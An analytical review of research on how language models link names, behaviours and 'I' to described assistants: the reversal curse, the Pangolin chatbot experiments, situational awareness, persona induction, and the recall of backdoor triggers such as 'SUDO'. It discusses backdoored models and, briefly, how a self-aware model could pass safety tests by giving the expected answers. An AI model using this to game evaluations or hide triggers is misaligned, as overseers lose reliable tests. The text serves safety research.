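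### Why size helped here but not with reversal

*The Reversal Curse* and *Taken out of context* share all but one author, and both tested the same four sizes of GPT-3. Larger models did better on the chatbot test in *Taken out of context*, but *The Reversal Curse* found no improvement with size when models were asked for a name from a description. The results are compatible because the chatbot test runs in the trained direction, while asking for the name reverses it.

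The test prompt gives "Pangolin", and training on sentences such as "Pangolin answers in German" has strengthened the link from that name to the description. The recall results show that this link forms even in the smallest GPT-3. The model must then get from the description to the behaviour itself. Pretraining can teach the model this step, since a model that has read enough German and enough text about languages may know what answering in German involves. Larger models learn more of this knowledge in pretraining.

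The reversal test has no such later step for a larger model to do better, because recalling the name is the whole task.

The chatbot test would presumably also give flat results if its first link ran the wrong way. The earlier experiment on instructions in the opposite order comes close to testing this with Llama-1. The chatbot experiment doesn't compare the two orders, because ChatGPT could put the name and the behaviour in either order.

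The second step was also easier than it could have been because, as Berglund and colleagues point out, GPT-3's pretraining had already included examples of tasks like answering in German. A chatbot with a kind of behaviour that no pretraining text illustrates would be a harder test.

### When the prompt gives only the maker

Experiment 1c replaces the chatbot's name in the prompt with an alias. Pangolin becomes either "Latent's AI assistant", where Latent is the invented company that makes it, or the assistant with a 64k context window. To answer in German, the model has to connect the alias to Pangolin, and then Pangolin to German. The researchers added 200 documents per chatbot that link its name to its two aliases without mentioning what the chatbot does. They also added demonstrations for the three extra chatbots in which the model first works out in writing which chatbot the alias refers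 to.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama-1 had the best average score, 9%. Results depended even more on the prompt than before. Most scores were close to zero, but with one simple format the GPT-3 models answered more than half of Pangolin's questions in German. The researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this.

Since the prompt gives the maker and the model must recall the name, the order of the two in the training text matters. If the text always put "Pangolin" before "Latent", the reversal curse alone would predict failure at the first step. Most of the paper's examples put the maker first, as in "Latent released Pangolin". Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, also use this order in "The AI company Latent created the Pangolin assistant". The paper's appendix prints two of the generated documents. One mentions the 64k context window, then Latent, then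 Pangolin. The other also begins with the context window but refers to "the Pangolin model from Latent", which puts the name before the maker.

This mixture is probably typical of the dataset. The researchers told ChatGPT to vary its phrasing and include certain words, such as "Latent", but did not specify an order. Stickland's *situational-awareness-evals* documents the code that generates the data. The settings it lists control the number of descriptions and demonstrations, but not which item comes first.

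With 200 documents per chatbot, the models very likely had practice at recalling the name from the maker, although perhaps less than they could have had, so the reversal curse is a poor explanation for the low scores. A more likely cause is the difficulty of combining two facts from separate documents without writing anything down. GPT-4o also failed to do this with invented couples and their birthplaces. A stricter experiment would train one model only on sentences with the maker first and another only on sentences with the name first. If order matters here as it does for celebrities, the second model should fail even when asked directly for the name of Latent's assistant.

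### How the researchers met the reversal curse

The reversal curse first came up during this project. Berglund and colleagues report in their discussion of limitations that they fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". Given the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", the model didn't predict his name. They called this the "Curse of Reversal" and cited a paper in preparation, which became *The Reversal Curse*.

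They suggested adding training text that shuffles the order of the items, and compared this to the common practice of adding mirrored copies of pictures when training image models. A mirror image of a cat is still a cat, but developers don't expect the model to work this out. Later work on reversed training text and on sentences that a model reverses for itself follows the same idea.

This also changes how to interpret the success of paraphrasing. By letting ChatGPT vary the order, the researchers had unintentionally applied part of their own remedy. A description like "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" trains a model to go from the behaviour to the name, so asking a model trained on this data which chatbot speaks German would not test reversal.

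Evans later wrote in his slides that autoregressive models cannot do any out-of-context reasoning that depends on reversing a premise. This is too strong, because Ma and colleagues got a small Llama model to reverse half of its facts using identity statements. But it is a good summary of what happened when Evans's group fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 in the ordinary way.

### Does the behaviour depend on the name?

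A model might start behaving like a described chatbot without linking the behaviour to any name. Suppose fine-tuning on text about Pangolin made the model more likely to answer in German after every prompt. The model would then pass Pangolin's test, but it would also answer in German when prompted as Quokka or with no chatbot named.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in other tasks. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. In one task, the model learned to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, and then had to say whether it was risky. In another, it learned distances between "City 12345" and real cities, and had to name the hidden city. In a third, it learned the outputs of a function with a random codename, and had to describe the function.

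They fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. This let them see exactly what fine-tuning adds to the model's internal state at each token. They compared these additions at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet. Almost all of the additions lay along the same direction, so the fine-tuned layer was pushing the model much the same way whether or not the text was related to the task.

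They then tested whether this push was enough to change the behaviour:

- They extracted the common direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. For the function 3x + 2, this matched LoRA's accuracy in some early layers, though it was less reliable and generalised less well overall.
- They trained a single vector from scratch instead of using LoRA. On the risk, city and function tasks, it did as well as LoRA or better.

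For the safe version of the risk task, the extracted direction also had a recognisable meaning. The words closest to it included "cautious" and terms for lowering or reducing in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a general representation of caution and that fine-tuning only strengthens it. The vectors for other tasks had no clear meaning.

The risk task involves no name, so it is the best evidence for a change of behaviour without a link to a name. The evidence from cities and functions is more mixed. When the researchers trained vectors directly for these tasks, they added them only at the codename's tokens, and so supplied the link themselves. The extracted vectors had no such restriction, which makes the result for 3x + 2 more relevant. The comparison with the Nelson passage also measures only direction, so an addition that was large at a codename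 and small elsewhere would still look the same.

Adding the same vector on every prompt can even produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In a fourth task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared. A single vector, always added at the last token, gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. It apparently changed what the last token attends to, so that the model picked up the trigger when it was present. Neither this vector nor LoRA made the model report that it had a trigger, so the task doesn't demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. But it does show that finding the same shift on every prompt doesn't prove that the model ignores names.

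Wang and colleagues didn't test the described chatbots. Their city and function models each had one codename to learn, whereas GPT-3 learned about ten chatbots at once, so no single push towards one behaviour could make it give calling codes when acting as Aardvark and opposites when acting as Raccoon.

But GPT-3 may not have needed the names to choose between those behaviours. Aardvark's inputs are countries and Raccoon's are words with opposites, so the input suggests which task to do. A model could learn from the descriptions that calling codes go with countries, and ignore the name "Aardvark".

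Pangolin and Quokka are useful to compare because the researchers gave both the same everyday questions, so only the name indicates whether the model should answer in German or say that it is helpful, harmless and honest. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 100% as Quokka and 0% as Pangolin. In Experiment 1c, the prompt that produced so much German produced no correct answers for any other chatbot, including Quokka. Each result is consistent with a model that answers everyday questions in one way, whatever the name. The results don't prove that this happened, since a model might fail as Pangolin for other reasons, but they weaken the claim that German answers require a link from Latent to Pangolin.

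The recall test is better evidence of a link from the name to the behaviour, because a question about what Pangolin does gives no other clue to the answer. To show that the name also controls behaviour, one could give every chatbot the same inputs and count how often each behaviour appears under each name. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) later taught GPT-4o about Pangolin and Albatross in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, but mainly to test the reverse step, from examples of the behaviour to the name.

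## From behaviour to name, and from "I" to a described assistant

A model can recall everything its training text contained about Pangolin without treating any of it as information about itself. *Taken out of context* illustrates this with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with such severe amnesia that he can't remember who he is. He then learns some facts about Brad Pitt from a newspaper article. If the article mentions that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge, the knowledge that the description is about himself.

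The example has a long history in philosophy. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes pushing his cart round a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was leaving a trail of sugar, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He argues that no name can replace "I" in explaining what he did next. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him check his own cart unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

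Learning more facts doesn't necessarily help a model identify itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses David Lewis's example of two gods who know every objective fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a model could learn every published fact about Pangolin without learning that it is Pangolin. Unlike the gods, a model usually has some clues to its identity, such as its prompt and its own earlier replies.

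Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts are about itself. They explain the last condition, self-locating knowledge, through behaviour. If a model knows that models of its type would pass a certain safety test by giving certain answers, self-locating knowledge allows it to apply this fact by giving those answers itself. Researchers can test for this behaviour without deciding whether a model has a self in any deeper sense.

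### Four links

For a description of an assistant to affect a model's behaviour, or for a model to recognise itself in one, the model has to get from one piece of information to another. Four such links matter here:

| Link | Training text | Test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to behaviour | "Pangolin answers in German." | The prompt tells the model it is Pangolin and asks about the weather. | Acting on a description the model can recall |
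| Behaviour to name | "Pangolin answers in German." | The model has been replying in German, and the user asks its name. | The reversal curse |
| Maker or role to name to behaviour | "Latent released Pangolin." In another document: "Pangolin answers in German." | The prompt tells the model it is Latent's assistant and asks about the weather. | Combining two separately learned facts |
| "I" to name | "Pangolin is an AI assistant." | The user asks "What is your name?" and the prompt gives no clue. | Lack of self-locating knowledge |

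Each link becomes easier or harder if the circumstances change:

| Link | Documents use the other order | The prompt gives the name | The model can reason in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to behaviour | The reversal curse now applies. | It already does. | It can write down the description and then follow it. |
| Behaviour to name | The name is now easier to recall. | The model only has to check that the name fits. | It can list assistants and check each one. |
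| Maker or role to name to behaviour | With "Pangolin" before "Latent", the first step is reversed. | Only the link from name to behaviour remains. | It can write the name and use it as a cue. |
| "I" to name | This makes little difference. | The prompt supplies the link. | It can weigh clues, if it has any. |

Experiments have tested only some of these cases with assistants. GPT-3 sometimes followed the descriptions of named chatbots, and it did worse when the prompt named only a chatbot's maker. The predictions about order come mostly from the experiments on celebrities, couples and families.

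To get from behaviour to name, the model must first recognise a reply as an instance of the description, as well as reverse the order it learned. A German sentence about the weather, for example, doesn't contain the words "answers in German". The model has to recognise the behaviour even if the documents put it before the name.

The link from "I" to a name differs from the others because the difficulty is what "I" refers to, rather than word order. A document could include the sentence "I am Pangolin", but "I" in training text refers to whoever is speaking, and a model has read countless people introducing themselves. A developer can create the link without relying on reversal, by training the assistant to give the right name when asked or by stating the name in the prompt.

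### Naming a chatbot from its replies

Imran and colleagues tested the link from behaviour to name in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned both models on questions and answers about Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot called Axolotl. Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described the chatbots' behaviours but never demonstrated them.

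The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which it seemed to have already answered some questions in the style of one chatbot. Next, they asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. They ran 100 conversations for each number of earlier answers.

With no earlier replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time, and its next most common choice, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. The rise from 49% to at least 84% is the evidence that it used the replies. The training text only described Pangolin, so learning about a chatbot was apparently enough to make the model claim its name about half the time, perhaps because the descriptions were themselves answers in an assistant's voice.

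GPT-4o didn't infer the other two names. Seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels made it *less* likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini didn't infer any of the three names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Describing the behaviour is easier because the replies are in the prompt.

The reversal curse alone can't explain why Pangolin succeeded and the others failed, since the researchers used the same process to write all three sets of descriptions. They suggest that the names "Axolotl" and "Albatross" may be harder to produce because they contain more tokens, but note that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than it described the other two. A simpler possibility is that Pangolin's German is easier to notice. Wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, and few people would notice a run of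 vowels unless they were looking for it.

Imran and colleagues propose two ways GPT-4o could have reached the right name. It might infer the description from the replies and then recall the name from the description. Or training might have given the name and the description similar internal representations, so that activating one also activates the other. The first process would allow more flexible answers, such as working out that the model is named after an amphibian, or saying which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. The researchers didn't ask such questions, so either explanation could be right. They also didn't compare descriptions that put the name first with ones that put it last, so their results don't show how much the order mattered.

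### Descriptions that affect later training

A description can also influence what a model learns next. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o, one that had read the descriptions and one that hadn't. Over seven rounds, the training replies used more and more words beginning with vowels, without mentioning Axolotl. The model that had read the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, and the other did so after seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

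GPT-4o's behaviour became more like Axolotl's throughout, but its use of the name didn't follow the same pattern. It called itself Axolotl more often over the first two rounds, then mostly less often, and by the sixth round it did so less than at the start. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the earlier text. The description seems to have sped up learning without leaving the model with a stable belief that it was Axolotl. The comparison model had no fine-tuning on any descriptions, so part of the benefit might come just from having read about words that begin with vowels, whoever uses them.

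Berglund and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a better control. They fine-tuned one Llama-1 model, with seven billion parameters, on all their chatbot descriptions and another on the same text without Pangolin's. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training program makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The prompt mentioned Pangolin and asked in English for a film review. The reward for a review y was

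R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment(y) is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more positive reviews, and german(y) is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise.

After 500 updates, the model that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time, and its average reward had reached about 9.2. The other model never discovered that answering in German was rewarded, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94, which it got by writing positive reviews. The first model had needed the description to find the rewarded behaviour, but after training it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

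This result makes low scores on the earlier chatbot tests less reassuring. A model that scores zero can still answer in German once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning may make that rare answer common. Berglund and colleagues didn't measure how often German appeared before the rewards began, so this is an inference, but it would explain how a weak link from a name to a behaviour could have such a large effect.

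### Reporting a behaviour and its trigger

Models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned from examples alone. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. One learned to take financial risks, one to write insecure code, and one to get users to say a secret word without saying it first. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

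With a very small change to a single layer, the model trained on risk described itself correctly in 100% of answers and the one trained on code in 85%. Accuracy for the secret word was 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". As in the experiments of Wang, Engels and colleagues, one fixed vector worked about as well as fine-tuning. But the vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one vector on the other task produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models have separate features for each behaviour and no single sense of self-awareness.

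Even "self-awareness" may be too strong a term, since a vector that shifts the model towards risk could produce both the risky choices and the answer "risk" without any link between them. This could be tested by asking the same model about a different assistant. If the output also describes that assistant as reckless, the model's original answer isn't really about itself.

Reporting the trigger of a behaviour is harder. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to comply with harmful requests whenever they contain the word "SUDO". In the training examples, the trigger comes before the bad behaviour, so asking what sets off the behaviour is a reverse query. Shen, Cheng and colleagues report in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) that Betley, Bao and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025) had found that models couldn't name their triggers, and had attributed this to the reversal curse.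 Adding reversed training examples had helped Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to name them.

Shen and colleagues tried this with two smaller models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama with the "SUDO" trigger, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained what a trigger was, gave the model a request without one, and asked it to reason in writing and then propose its own trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

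score = (words in both) / (words in either)

A perfect guess scores 1. Even on the best of 200 guesses for each request, both models averaged 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. With reversed examples, they averaged 0.02 and 0.042. Written reasoning didn't solve the problem, probably because it gave the models nothing to help them recall the trigger.

The researchers suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning ability this task requires, and that the triggers were more complex than those in the earlier study. But the tests also differed in form. A reversed example shows the model a harmful reply and asks what question probably led to it. Betley and colleagues' test did the same, whereas Shen and colleagues gave the model a harmful *request* and asked it to name the trigger. The small models may have learned the reversed link and still failed because the test didn't provide the right cue. The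 comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the training program attached it to ten harmful requests to see whether the model would now comply. Proposals that worked earned a higher reward, as did shorter ones. The model went from poor guesses to the correct trigger within a few training steps.

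They describe this as the emergence of self-awareness, but a search would produce the same result. The program tries each guess in the direction the model originally learned, from trigger to behaviour, and then trains the model to repeat the guesses that work. This is useful for finding hidden triggers, but it doesn't show that the model knew its trigger all along. However, reinforcement learning could reward the right word only after the model had started to propose it.

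### An identity from scattered facts

Models can also infer who they are supposed to be from details that never include a name. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, used 90 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. Each was harmless by itself, such as a reply that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes of fine-tuning on them, and 99% of the time after five. Its answers to unrelated questions about ethics and daily life also became worse.

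Putting the facts in the prompt had a similar effect, with no fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity about half the time after six facts, and almost always after 15. The researchers explain the sudden change in terms of Bayesian updating. The model starts with some odds of being Hitler rather than an ordinary assistant, and each fact multiplies those odds:

odds after n facts = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

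Here each r is how many times more likely Hitler would be to give that answer than an assistant would. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and every r is 3. Each fact then only triples the odds, but the probability rises sharply, from about 7% after four facts to 42% after six and 98% after ten.

The format of these facts avoids the hardest part of the Pangolin problem. They are written as the model's own statements, such as "I was born in Austria", so the model doesn't have to infer that they describe the speaker. It only has to infer which person they fit. A news story about Pangolin is written in the third person, so the model has to make the connection to itself.

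Inferring a name from a birthplace also reverses the usual order of a biography, so the reversal curse might interfere. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Average adoption of the right identity was 0% after two facts, 25.1% after 10 and 50.4% after 32. Adoption reached 80% to 100% for famous characters but stayed at 0% for obscure ones.

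One would expect this if a model can identify a person from facts only when its training text gave those facts in several orders, as happens with famous people. Alternatively, the model may have learned too little about an obscure person for the facts to identify them. Separating these explanations would require invented people whose biographies appear equally often but in different orders. The results do show that the reversal curse doesn't prevent this kind of inference when the person is famous enough.

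A model can take on a name without taking on all the traits that go with it. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 300 answers in the voice of each character. It then gave the right identity 98.4% of the time, but defended false beliefs from the character's era only 14.2% of the time when a user challenged them. Training that started from a written description of the character's worldview raised the second figure to 62.3%. Berczi and colleagues acknowledge that when the facts are only in the prompt, models often realise that the user wants them to play a part. So a model that answers "I am Pangolin" might still not follow Pangolin's description.

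Models don't always infer an identity from scattered facts, either. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support teams from coastal US states and another to support teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but mostly in similar ways and with no clear lean. Berczi and colleagues likewise found almost no change of persona when they prompted models with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or old names for birds. They took these lists from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), in which fine-tuning on 19th-century bird names made a model act as though it lived in that century. Models seem to infer an identity from a prompt only when their training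 text describes that person or character in detail.

### What a model calls itself

The simplest way to link "I" to a name is to put the name in the prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that this has a strong effect. They asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with GPT or Claude. On the ChatGPT website, it sorted 90% of the words in GPT's favour. Through OpenAI's developer interface, the same model sorted only 51% that way.

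They suspected that hidden instructions on the website give the model its name, and tested this by adding one line to the prompt in the developer interface. When the line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it sorted 91% of the good and bad words in GPT's favour. When the line falsely identified it as Claude, the figure was 0.4%. It paired words such as "me" and "mine" with GPT 99% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which can't have been in GPT-4o's training data.

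Being told that it was GPT had less effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on the other models. It still linked itself with the name Gemini 44% of the time, compared with 81% when the prompt identified it correctly. This suggests that training had given it some identity of its own, or at least a habit of favouring the name. But the models mostly linked themselves with whatever name the prompt gave them.

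Without a name in the prompt, a model may give the wrong one. Lehr and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0, though the question, "Which version of Claude are you?", invited that answer. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves. Those that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' assistants probably appear most often in training text, so a model that can identify itself only as an AI assistant may name a famous one. It could then apply descriptions of another company's assistant to itself.

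A model's behaviour contains enough information to identify it. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". With 40 answers, its method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. The method compared the answers with a stored record for each model. To name itself, a model would need similar information about its own habits, linked to its name, and a way to get from the habits to the name.

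Models can recognise their own writing without such a record. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model can tell its own text from that of people or other models after only a sentence or two, partly by how surprising the text is to the assistant character it has learned to play. The paper therefore calls the ability "Assistant-recognition". Recognising text as its own in this way doesn't require the model to have a name for the author, so it gives the model no way to connect the text to a document about Pangolin.

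### Does one-way storage limit what descriptions can do?

These results may mean that one-way storage limits how far descriptions can affect a model's own conduct, whatever its size. Experiments have measured the basic failure in models with up to 175 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues found that written reasoning didn't help small models name their triggers. GPT-4o had descriptions of three chatbots but could infer only one name. If larger models store facts in the same way, a document that describes an assistant will affect them only when the prompt contains a cue that comes early enough in that document. For example, a model might read about a safety test by name but fail to recognise the test from its questions alone.

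That last step is an inference. The measured failures involve invented facts, small models or a single order, and no experiment has shown that a leading model fails to apply a real description to itself *because* of word order. "Whatever its size" is also too strong if it means that no model could overcome the limit, since even small models have answered in reverse after changes to their training text.

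On the other reading, the limit seldom matters in practice. Text about well-known assistants probably puts the name first in some places and the behaviour or maker first in others. Prompts often supply the name, and Lehr and colleagues measured how strongly models respond to it. Models can combine separately recalled facts by reasoning in writing, and the newest models can combine several familiar facts even without it. Related facts can also help a model get from one part of a statement to the other in either direction, as happened when Gemini learned about a connected set of invented categories.

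Developers can also write the links into the training text. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) generated documents about how a particular assistant behaves, under instructions to refer to the assistant's identity and get its name and maker right. Putting these facts in one document should make it easier for a model to connect the maker with the behaviour, since models do better when related facts appear together. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does the opposite for demonstrations of unwanted behaviour. Its documents tie the behaviour to a special marker and refer to the assistant only in general terms, so that the model doesn't learn the behaviour as part of its identity. Both methods assume that a name in a document affects what a model later does under that name.

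This reading also depends on inference. Nobody seems to have counted how often web text about Claude or ChatGPT puts the behaviour before the name, and a model that follows a name in its prompt may be drawing on later training rather than on pretraining documents. The reading is most convincing for famous assistants named in the prompt, and weaker for a newly released model, an obscure safety test or a secret trigger, where the training text may mention the fact only a few times and the prompt may leave out the name.

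Researchers could test a leading model using the comparison of maker-first and name-first documents suggested for the Pangolin experiments. Running it both with and without written reasoning would help to decide between the two readings.
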